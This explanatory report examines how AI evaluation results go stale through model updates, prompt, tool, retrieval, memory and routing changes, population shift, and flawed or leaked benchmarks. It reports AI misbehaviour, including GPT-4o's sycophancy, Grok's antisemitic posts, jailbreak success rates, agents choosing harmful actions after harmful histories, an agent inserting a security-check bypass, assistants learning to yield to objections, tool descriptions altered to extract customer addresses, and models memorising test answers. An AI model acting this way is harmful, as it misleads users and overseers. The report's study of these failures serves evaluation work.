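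Other tasks gave less dramatic results. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of those may have gone from one wrong answer to another, so between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4% went from wrong to right. The model became more resistant to misuse. A well-known trick for getting around its refusals worked on 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. Chen and colleagues also mention ChatLog, a project that tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were below 5%.

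On a survey of opinions, they ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice to measure how often its answers changed without an update. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% differed between March and June. This check deserves copying, because without it a tester can mistake ordinary randomness for the effect of an update. The 2.3% of regressions between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash could partly be such randomness. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini runs three times and found that average accuracy barely moved, but many answers can change while the average stays steady, as with the 3,000 refund requests.

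### Two failures that passed the developers' tests

Developers test their own updates, and two of them have explained how a bad one got through.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

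According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had generally done well before release in offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy to support their impression, and the company released the update because of the users' reactions. It didn't announce the update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle.

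The cause is relevant to fine-tuning in general. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If OpenAI is right, ordinary, harmless data about what people like helped weaken a safeguard, and tests of ability did not detect it. The retailer's test might have missed it too, unless enough of the 3,000 requests came from customers pressing for refunds they weren't due.

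The second case involved no training. In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. From 5 August, one fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for very long inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers increased the number sent to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

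A 3,000-request test in mid-August would probably have missed the problem. About 24 requests would have gone to the wrong servers. If a quarter of those failed as a result, the retailer would have counted 36 failures instead of 30, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the worst hour, 480 requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and the same assumption gives 120 extra failures. The retailer would have noticed that many, but only if it had run its test in that hour.

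The misrouting was also uneven. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too, and about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon were affected much less, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of requests. For Google's customers, it stayed below 0.0004%. Although the model had the same name everywhere, a test result from one host would have been a poor guide to how it performed on another.

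Another of the faults came from mixing number formats. Anthropic's software calculated the probabilities of the next word in a 16-bit format, but ran some steps in a 32-bit format. Small rounding differences between the formats could change which word ranked as most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable word from consideration. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a second error, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

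Anthropic's own tests did not catch the decline. The company says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that grades only the final answer can miss them. It also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules restricted its engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, which further slowed the investigation. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

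### When the old version disappears

A customer with a snapshot can put off an update only until the provider retires the snapshot. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) examined how updates change the results a prompt gives. They tested five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family on labelling texts as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts and two collections of text. They treated every pair of an older and a newer version as a possible update.

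Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 combinations (58.8%). This figure overstates the risk for a customer who upgrades to every release, because many of the pairs skip one or more versions. Between consecutive releases in the results table, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 combinations and rose in the other 16.

Anyone who wanted to stay with OpenAI's text-completion models had to make one of the updates, because OpenAI planned to withdraw text-davinci-003 in January 2024 and offered gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a replacement. The table shows how the four prompts performed on 1,000 public comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

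| Prompt | Public comments | GitHub discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction before the text | 86.2% to 68.8% | 65.5% to 63.8% |
| Short instruction after the text | 81.4% to 51.8% | 67.2% to 79.3% |
| Detailed instruction | 93.8% to 73.3% | 64.4% to 77.0% |
| Short instruction with two examples | 93.3% to 82.0% | 65.5% to 79.3% |

The same replacement worsened results for every prompt on one collection and improved them for three of the four prompts on the other. It also changed which prompt was best for the public comments. The detailed instruction had been slightly ahead before the replacement, but the prompt with two examples led by 8.7 points afterward.

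However, accuracy is an odd measure for the public comments, because only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model in the study. The lowest score in the table reflects 482 errors, and at least 441 of them must have been on harmless comments. The new model's main fault there was flagging too many harmless comments, which matters to a moderator but is a different failure from missing abuse.

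Across all the updates, 10.9% of answers regressed, meaning they went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where accuracy improved, at least one correct answer was still lost. Toxic texts made up 42.5% of the GitHub discussions but 90% of the regressions. In 63.8% of regressions, the model had given the same answer in all 20 attempts, so checking only the answers a model is unsure of would miss these.

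Keeping the old version also means missing the new one's improvements. Yu and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 caused regressions in 6.7% of grades, while going back caused them in 21.8%. Sheng and Lu tried a compromise, sending the 10% of requests that seemed most at risk of regression to the old model and the rest to the new one. In one test on school mathematics problems, this caught 40% of the regressions. But the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right, and only one of the three tests they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

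The compromise works only while the old model is still running. The original GPT-5 snapshot, for example, shuts down in December, and customers can't query it after that. If the retailer had built its assistant on that snapshot and saved all 3,000 answers, it could still compare them with the successor's answers request by request. But if it had saved only the total of 30 failures, and the successor also failed 30 times, it could not tell whether the switch had caused no regressions or as many as 30.

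## How much do results change when only the prompt, tools or documents change?

An operator that keeps the same snapshot can still get very different results. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word from all the text in its input, which includes the system prompt, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, stored memories and the user's message. New text in any of these places changes the probabilities, even though the weights stay the same. Settings, filters and routing instead determine how long the model reasons, which messages get through and which model answers.

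### Wording and format

Researchers have reported that trivial edits to a prompt can have large effects on results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning, and another that found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points.

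The Llama figure comes from a 2023 model, and rigid scoring may explain part of such gaps. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. One common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

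Individual answers varied more than the averages. Human assessors checked 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and on 27% of these questions at least one of the 12 prompts changed whether the answer was right. A reworded prompt could therefore leave the refund assistant's failure rate at 1% while changing which customers get the wrong decision, just as a model update can.

The choice of measure can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), Thakur, An and colleagues reworded school mathematics problems without changing the answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the original problems, but it got both the original and every rewording right for only 38.2% of them. Each problem had about 20 rewordings on average across the paper's three benchmarks. If each of 20 rewordings had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, a model would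 get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The 38.2% is therefore compatible with a typical rewording lowering accuracy by a few percentage points.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy from each type of change, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
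|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models handled extra characters much better than the small Llama model, but they didn't handle typos much better. Each result comes from a single run, so some of these drops may be due to chance. Small drops still matter for a system that rarely fails. Losing 1.6 points would raise the refund assistant's failure rate from 1% to 2.6%.

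### What a system prompt changes

A new instruction can make a model better at a decision, or it can simply make one answer more likely. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt and recorded which requests each model refused. Their two measures come from signal detection theory:

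d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means that it refuses both kinds of request more readily.

The average c, which measures bias against refusing, was 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusal and 0.553 with prompts that emphasised direct answers. All 13 models shifted in the same direction. The prompts had weaker effects on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and these effects varied between models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4.0% to 6.7%.

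The retailer's instruction to be generous in doubtful cases would probably work similarly, producing fewer wrong refusals and more wrong payments. Whether the total rose or fell would depend on how many doubtful requests the test contained.

The evidence for the newest models is limited because Gupta and Tanwisuth used only 28 to 30 requests for each of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 850 for the open-weight models.

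*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined the internal processing of 17 models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights, and found that instructions about persona and format altered it deeply, while safety instructions barely did. An operator who adds a line about tone may therefore change more than intended, and a safety line elsewhere in the prompt may not offset the change.

### Grok in July 2025

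On 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code that supplies instructions to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions and ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. In a statement reproduced in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*, xAI attributed the failure to this code and said it was independent of the underlying language model.

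xAI ran experiments on the instructions to find the ones responsible. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, reprints the company's explanation. It names three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

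xAI concluded that Grok sometimes ignored its core values to be engaging, and that matching users' tone led it to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The behaviour depended on the posts as well as the instructions, so a test with polite posts might have found nothing wrong.

The company's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The two changes came within days of each other, and the explanation that Willison reprints contains no measurements that separate their effects.

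### Settings and the harness

On ARC-AGI-3, changing only the reasoning effort setting moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 45 points in the Standard harness. An operator can change this setting deliberately, but the provider can also change it by picking a new default.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of user complaints in 2026 to three changes in the Claude Code product. None of the changes affected customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

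| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results in internal tests; users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Prompt line that limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation |

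Anthropic lowered the effort setting because long reasoning sometimes made the product appear frozen. It told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the new default.

Anthropic intended the second change to save money by clearing the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. But the software also cleared it at every later turn, so the model worked with less and less record of its reasons.

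The third change added a line to the prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A regular user of Opus 4.6 could have encountered six changes in 47 days, counting the three reversals, while the model's weights stayed the same. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public.

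### Retrieved documents

Retrieved documents can supply facts the model lacks, but they also change the task from answering a question to summarising sources. Safety training may not have prepared the model for that second task.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared 11 models with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They asked 5,592 harmful questions, gave the models the five most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs when testing with RAG, and used an automated judge to classify the answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for four of the models.

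| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Overall, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were unsafe rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Unsafe documents explain only a small part of the increase, because 94.7% of the document sets contained no harmful answer. In some cases the model turned harmless information into harmful advice, such as using a passage about police GPS trackers to explain how to evade pursuit. In others it added dangerous details from its training, even though it was instructed to use only the documents.

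The retrieval tests also used a different instruction from the tests without documents, so the documents may not be responsible for the whole increase.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a follow-up on five small open-weight models, confirms only part of this result. It controlled which documents each model received. When one of the documents contained the answer to the harmful question, unsafe responses rose in every model. Qwen2.5 answered 82.9% of the harmful questions accurately, up from 15.9% without documents. Documents on the same topic that lacked the answer caused a clear increase in unsafe responses only in Qwen2.5. Unrelated documents produced the safest results of all, so the added length alone doesn't seem to cause the problem.

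Neither study covers the current commercial models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They also ran each test only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small increase in the earlier study suggests that good safety training can carry over to retrieval, but an operator would have to test its own combination of model and documents.

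Ordinary accuracy depends on the documents too. On 1,000 harmless questions, the same five models scored between 82% and 92% when they had a document with the answer, but between 20% and 33% when the researchers mixed in distracting documents and limited the amount of useful text. If the retailer added several thousand product manuals to the collection that holds its returns policy, the search might fetch the wrong passages more often, even if the policy stayed the same.

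### Tools that change after approval

A model receives each tool's name and a short description of what the tool does and what information it needs. It uses the description to determine when to call the tool, and the tool's output is added to the text the model works from. Editing the description can therefore change when the model calls the tool, and different output can lead to a different answer.

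Tools often run on another company's computers. Suppose the retailer approved a courier's parcel-tracking tool before the test on 1 October. The courier can still change the tool's program at any time, and it can also change the tool's description if the assistant's harness fetches the description each time it connects. If the tool used to return the delivery date and now returns the dispatch date, the assistant will overestimate how long customers have had their goods and refuse some refunds they are due.

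A dishonest owner could get a harmless tool approved and then add an instruction to its description that every query include the customer's home address. The tool's name would still match the retailer's list of approved tools. Comparing the new description with a saved copy would reveal the added instruction, but not a change to the program on the courier's computers.

Researchers have published little on how much results change when only the prompt, tools or documents change. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps and often use tools. It classes only 14 of them as mainly about validity over time.

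### Filters and routing

A filter is usually a separate program, so replacing it can change the service without changing what the model writes. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three such programs to judge their models' responses, and the results often differed. Among responses to questions about fraud and scams, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%, Llama Guard 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, none of which is specifically about fraud. A retailer that switched from WildGuard to ShieldGemma would let through many more answers about scams.

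An assistant's failure rate can change when its operator routes requests differently, even if the models themselves perform as they did in their own tests. Suppose the main model fails on 1% of requests and a cheaper one on 4%. If the operator starts to send 30% of requests to the cheaper model, the overall failure rate nearly doubles to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%, assuming both models receive equally difficult requests.

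### Memory and learning during use

When an assistant stores notes about earlier conversations and reads them later, its configuration changes with every conversation. The retailer probably ran its 3,000 requests with an empty memory. A month later, two customers who ask for the same refund may get assistants that have read different notes.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested how past actions affect a model's next choice, using 100 invented scenarios in which an AI agent had already taken three harmful steps, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it. The model then chose among two safe and two harmful next actions. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful action. When a sentence was added telling them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

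The added sentence had little effect without the harmful history. When all three earlier steps were safe, none of the 17 models chose a harmful action in more than 8% of scenarios. Testing the prompt only with a safe history, or the harmful history only with a neutral prompt, would have missed the problem in those four models.

The number of harmful steps also mattered. With the added sentence, GPT-5.5 chose a harmful action in at most 3% of scenarios after one harmful step and in 76% after two. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 44% after one and 98% after two. A system with a similar instruction could therefore pass a test and then behave much worse after a few more entries in its memory.

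The experiment used forged histories and, where possible, had reasoning switched off, so these percentages don't predict how often deployed agents misbehave. But a retailer could easily write a milder version of the instruction, such as asking the assistant to treat customers consistently with past decisions. A record of a few wrong payments in the assistant's memory might then lead it to make more.

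Learning during use would go further by changing the model's weights. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Testing each version once makes sense only if the version stays the same until the next release. If the model learns from its users, its weights may be different an hour after the test, and there is no new version number to prompt another test.

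An Oxford AIGI essay gives the example of a coding assistant that sometimes refuses risky requests. Many users who object have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to give in when users object. Nobody has attacked it or decided to relax its rules, but the original test of its refusals no longer describes its behavior. The essay offers no measurements and says that this kind of learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale.

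The essay also distinguishes weights from memory. An operator can delete a harmful document or note, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to worry more about learning, but the essay goes too far when it treats a test of a model with frozen weights as valid until the next update. In Rodríguez Salgado's experiment, adding one more harmful step to the history changed GPT-5.5's choices in most scenarios, even though the weights stayed the same.

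Some systems also rewrite their own prompts and tools. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent revised another's instructions. Contaminated test tasks led the first agent to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

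Testing can itself change a system of this kind. If the refund assistant stores what it learns from each request, running the 3,000 test cases adds 3,000 sets of notes to its memory. The retailer could remove them by restoring a saved copy of the memory afterwards, but the result would apply only to the assistant with that saved memory.

### New abilities

Most of these changes make an existing kind of error more or less common. The old failure rate may be wrong after a prompt edit, but the retailer can rerun the same 3,000 requests and count the same kinds of failure. If the system gains a new ability, however, the old test may contain no cases that use it.

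Suppose the retailer had first used its assistant only to recommend decisions, and an employee made the payments. In 3,000 requests, the assistant wrongly recommended payment 10 times, and the employee caught eight of those mistakes. The retailer then gives the assistant access to the payment system and removes the employee from the process. If the assistant's recommendations are as accurate as before, wrong payments rise from two to 10 per 3,000 requests.

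The assistant can also make mistakes that were impossible before. It could pay the same refund twice, send money to the wrong account or retry a payment that had already gone through. The original test gives no estimate for any of these. Direct access to money would also attract fraudsters, who would send requests unlike those in the test.

An update to an existing tool can give the assistant a new ability. If the courier adds parcel redirection to its tracking tool, the assistant can send goods to a different address. The retailer should treat this as a new ability even if the courier calls it a minor release.

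A change that adds no new ability can still do serious harm. Grok could already post on X before July 2025, and the old instructions only changed what it posted. Knowing whether a change adds an ability is more useful for deciding what to test than for ranking the danger. The retailer can usually start with its old test cases after a prompt edit, provided they cover the situations the new instruction affects. If it adds payment access, it also needs new cases and a new definition of failure.

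The retailer can still use the old cases to check whether the assistant makes the right refund decisions. It should run them with the payment tool connected because, as Mirto and colleagues point out, agent failures often arise from how the model, memory and tools work together. Testing the tool separately would not show whether its description had made the assistant more likely to pay.

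## Can a result go out of date when the system has not changed?

The result of 1 October can go out of date even if the retailer freezes everything in its refund assistant, from the model's weights to the returns policy. Customers may start sending different requests, or someone may discover that the test was faulty or too weak.

### When the requests change

A population shift is a change in who uses a system or what they ask of it, while the system itself stays the same. Suppose 90% of the October requests were routine and 10% were disputed, meaning that the customer and the retailer disagreed about what had happened. The assistant failed 0.5% of the routine requests and 5.5% of the disputed ones. After Christmas, the share of disputed requests rises to 40%:

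October: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1.0%

January: 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5.5% = 2.5%

The assistant handles each kind of request as well as it did before, but it now fails two and a half times as often.

The retailer can work out the new rate without another test if it recorded which October requests were disputed. The new rate is less certain than the original 1% because it depends heavily on only 300 disputed requests. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 3.8%, three times as wide as the original interval.

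Zhao describes how a tester can prepare for this by including more of the failure-prone cases than occur in real use, then weighting the results by how often each kind occurs in practice. If the retailer had tested 1,500 requests of each kind, its interval for January would have been about 2.0% to 3.0%, and its October estimate would have been just as precise as before.

Reweighting assumes that the assistant still fails 5.5% of disputed requests. If many of the January disputes come from fraudsters using a trick that nobody used in October, the retailer can't rely much on the old cases and has to test new ones.

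### Instacart in March 2020

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, used a machine-learning model to predict whether a shop would have an item in stock. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that starting in mid-March, the company's accuracy figure fell from 93% to 61%. Customers had begun to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese, but the model had learned from data on normal shopping.

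The meaning of the percentage is not entirely clear. Vanian treats it as the model's accuracy but also links it to how many items shoppers found in the shops. VentureBeat reported a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items being found at the beginning of March, which may be the same decline. Empty shelves would reduce how many items shoppers found even if the model's predictions were perfect.

Instacart needed new observations, because reweighting old records would not have solved its problem. People ordered more toilet paper, but the shops also ran out of it, so a prediction that was right for one product in one shop in February could be wrong for the same product and shop in March. The company began training the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the figure had recovered to about 85%.

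Instacart's director of machine learning described the shorter period as a trade-off between the amount of data and its freshness. The retailer would face the same trade-off when choosing cases for a January test. Requests from the past week would best reflect current use, but there would be fewer of them, so the interval would be wider.

Instacart at least got quick feedback, because its shoppers marked each item as found or not found. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, suspect that the company still noticed the drop too late. They also cite Zillow, a property company that overpaid for houses because nobody had adjusted its pricing algorithm to a changing market. Zillow lost $304 million and closed its house-buying business in November 2021. The retailer would probably hear from angry customers who were wrongly refused a refund, but few people complain about a refund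 they should not have received.

### When another system changes

An update to one AI system can cause a population shift in another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives an invented example of a hospital that uses four systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give. The third monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm sooner for those with a high risk rating. The fourth uses the third system's output to help allocate beds.

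The vendor of the risk system then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so EU rules would probably not require a new assessment. But the ratings that the anaesthesia and alarm systems receive no longer mean the same thing as the ratings used to test them. The alarm system may therefore perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

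Suppose the old version of the risk system rated 300 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and the new version rates 200. A hundred patients in the same condition as before now have to get sicker before the alarm sounds. That may be appropriate if the new ratings are better, but the alarm system's vendor chose its thresholds to suit the old ratings. Neither system's own test result can show whether the alarms are still appropriate, because the failure could lie in how the two systems work together. The hospital would need to test them together on recent patients' records, feeding the new ratings into the alarm system.

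### When the test contains mistakes

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR gives each model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

Probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when t equals h.

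Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so their curves reach 50% near the longest task lengths in the collection, where few tasks constrain the curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) found that correcting the mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR only had to refit the curves, because the mistake did not affect the models' recorded successes and failures.

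Even the corrected figures depend on details that seem to have little to do with long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes as an experiment, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a perfect record on short tasks made the curve steeper. The 20% correction is fairly small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

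Changing the tasks had a larger effect than changing the curve. In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to include longer tasks and to fix or remove those that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Random variation between runs and new testing software explain part of these differences.

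Mistakes in a test can also make correct answers count as failures. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 problems in real open-source software, and hidden tests check each fix. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one problem, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned.

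The audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so it was more likely to find tests that reject good fixes than tests that accept bad ones. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, found both faults, and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass.

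Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found even more errors in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the institute corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% of the benchmark in total. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores are higher on the new version but the ranking of models is similar. The old scores therefore probably still showed which of two models was better at mathematics, but they underestimated how much mathematics a model could do.

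### When the questions leak

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, some of which may contain test questions and their answers. A model trained on an answer can reproduce it without being able to solve similar problems. A buyer can then learn less from the score about how the model will handle new work.

OpenAI began to suspect that SWE-bench Verified had leaked when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions did not specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included information about that setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so from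 a problem's ID alone.

OpenAI states that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. Leaks raise scores, while tests that reject good fixes lower them, so nobody can correct an old SWE-bench score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

A leak cannot affect a model that has already finished training. If the retailer published its 3,000 requests in November 2026, its October result would still be valid. But a successor trained in 2027 could score misleadingly well on the same requests, and the retailer might then replace a good model with a worse one.

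Testers can check for leaks by comparing scores on public and private questions, but a large gap may have another cause. METR found that removing the public tasks usually changed a model's time horizon by 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, removing them cut the time horizon by 40%, from almost 12 hours to just over seven. METR suspects that a few long tasks happened to suit this model particularly well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible for the drop.

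### When testers get better at testing

A low score may mean that the tester didn't give the model a fair chance. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it better instructions, more time or useful tools. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the institute let models use ten times as much text on each problem, because they were increasingly reaching the limit. It then retested some recent models.

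Two testers can get very different results for the same model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's report that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems with Epoch's result of 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. The figures don't show how much each contributed, so better elicitation may explain only some of the gap.

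Better elicitation makes some results out of date but not others. The retailer tested the assistant with the same prompt and harness that customers use. If a researcher finds a prompt that halves the model's errors, the retailer's 1% figure is still correct until the retailer adopts that prompt. But if a tester had concluded that the same model could not break into a company's network, that conclusion would last only until someone found a technique that works, because an attacker with access to the model can choose any prompt and harness.

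A test can also become too easy for the systems it measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which would take a person more than 30 hours. Models that complete nearly every task have too few failures to tell them apart, and better analysis of the old runs cannot fix that, so METR needs longer tasks.

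### When old records can be reused

In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two of FrontierMath's hardest problems. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch regraded the saved answers and found that five models or model settings had solved the problem. The other fault was in the problem's wording. Epoch couldn't regrade those answers because the models had answered the wrong question, so it ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10%.

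The retailer could apply the same distinction to its October records:

| What has changed or come to light | What the retailer can reuse | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| More requests are disputed | All 3,000 results, if it labelled the disputed ones | Reweight the results |
| Fraudsters adopt a new trick | Results for the other kinds of request | Test cases of the new kind and add them to the estimate |
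| A new law entitles more customers to refunds | All the saved decisions | Grade them against the new law |
| The judge overlooked refunds of the wrong amount | All the saved answers | Grade them again |
| Some test requests left out the delivery date | Results for the other requests | Correct the faulty requests and rerun them |
| The model had seen some of the requests in training | Results for requests it cannot have seen | Write new requests and keep them private |

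After a provider retires a model, evaluators can still regrade its saved outputs but can't rerun requests. METR calculated new time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier results, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

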